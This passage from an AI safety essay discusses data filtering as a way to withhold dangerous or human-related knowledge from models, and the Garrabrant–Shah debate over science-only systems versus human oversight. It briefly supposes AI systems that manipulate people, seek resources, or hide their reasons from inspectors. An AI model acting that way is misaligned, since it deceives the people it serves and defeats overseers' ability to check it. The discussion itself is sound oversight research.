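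The effects of filtering can also survive deliberate attempts to teach the missing subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters still resisted learning about biological threats after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed medical knowledge while training on filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

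However, these are delays that enough of the right data can overcome. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also reports that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for some narrow scientific topics. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss model was ineffective. It is still unclear whether filtering can remove a harmful ability that is closely tied to useful ones.

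Information about human behaviour is probably harder to filter out of training data than medical information, because medical text has its own vocabulary, while traces of people occur in almost every laboratory record, often in fields that look purely technical. Casper and colleagues note that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered through their training data. It is unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from data that has passed a filter. The scattered pieces could look as harmless as the daily pattern of rejected samples in the Istanbul hospital log.

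*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data, and that with enough computing power, general training worked best without filtering. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better at scale, because they were trying to remove a subject, while Mohri was trying to improve overall performance. But Mohri's result suggests that larger models could make more use of whatever traces a filter leaves behind.

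A certified bound covers whatever a model could infer about people from the data, including information that a filter would miss because its designers didn't recognise it.

Neither covers what the system learns after training, when people give it tasks, correct its mistakes and react to its answers. A hundred yes/no replies from users can carry up to 100 bits, more than the 66-bit limit for a shuffled log of 10,000 runs. Shah made a similar point about very capable systems. A science system that sought more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and could learn about them quickly. The premise is therefore more plausible for a system that answers narrow technical questions and keeps no memory of its users than for one that runs a laboratory with them.

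### Whether to give up human oversight

Even if the premises held, a developer might not want such a system. In their conversation, Garrabrant and Shah both doubted that a science-only approach was likely to succeed, but they drew different conclusions about whether a developer would want such a system.

The original 2019 case for avoiding human models stressed independent audits and the damage from coding errors. By 2021, Garrabrant thought the best reason was instead that inspectors could draw a clearer line. With 20 years of hard work, he thought, they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. If a system should not be thinking about people at all, inspectors need only the easier distinction.

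Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He favoured methods such as iterated amplification, in which people working with AI assistants break hard problems into easier ones and a new system learns from the results. A system trained this way would learn something about people, but he expected its overseers to be able to prevent manipulation. He thought how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so an overseen physics system might still know fairly little about them.

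Leaving out people's feedback on a system's reasoning has its own risk. The system has to discover how to reason by trial and error, through something like evolution, and its methods may be alien and hard to inspect. Garrabrant agreed that this danger was real. He argued that it differs in kind from the danger of manipulation, so researchers should work on both, and that far fewer were working on systems without human models.

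Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed about how useful a system that doesn't model humans would be. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that some scientific work doesn't require modeling humans. But he would have bet that a system couldn't be trained to reason well about science in general without learning from people, and he expected systems that tried to be uncompetitive. Considering the whole plan for making AI safe, he thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wanted to keep the other option open because none of the plans satisfied him. He saw a science system as a temporary tool, perhaps for developing brain scanning, and agreed that people would eventually have to bring in human values.

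Shah also thought a science-only system would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more capable than people, but the more frightening one if its abilities grew without limit.

A low limit on leakage from metadata would help Garrabrant's plan more than Shah's. If the training data could supply only a few bits about people, signs that the system had a detailed model of people would be a clear warning that information had come from somewhere else. Under Shah's plan, inspectors would expect to find some human modelling, and the metadata would probably be a minor source of it. If overseers grade 10,000 steps of a system's reasoning on a five-point scale, the grades can carry up to 23,000 bits about what the overseers approve of, which is about 350 times the limit for the shuffled log. Removing the timestamps would therefore give little protection to a developer who chooses close human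 oversight.
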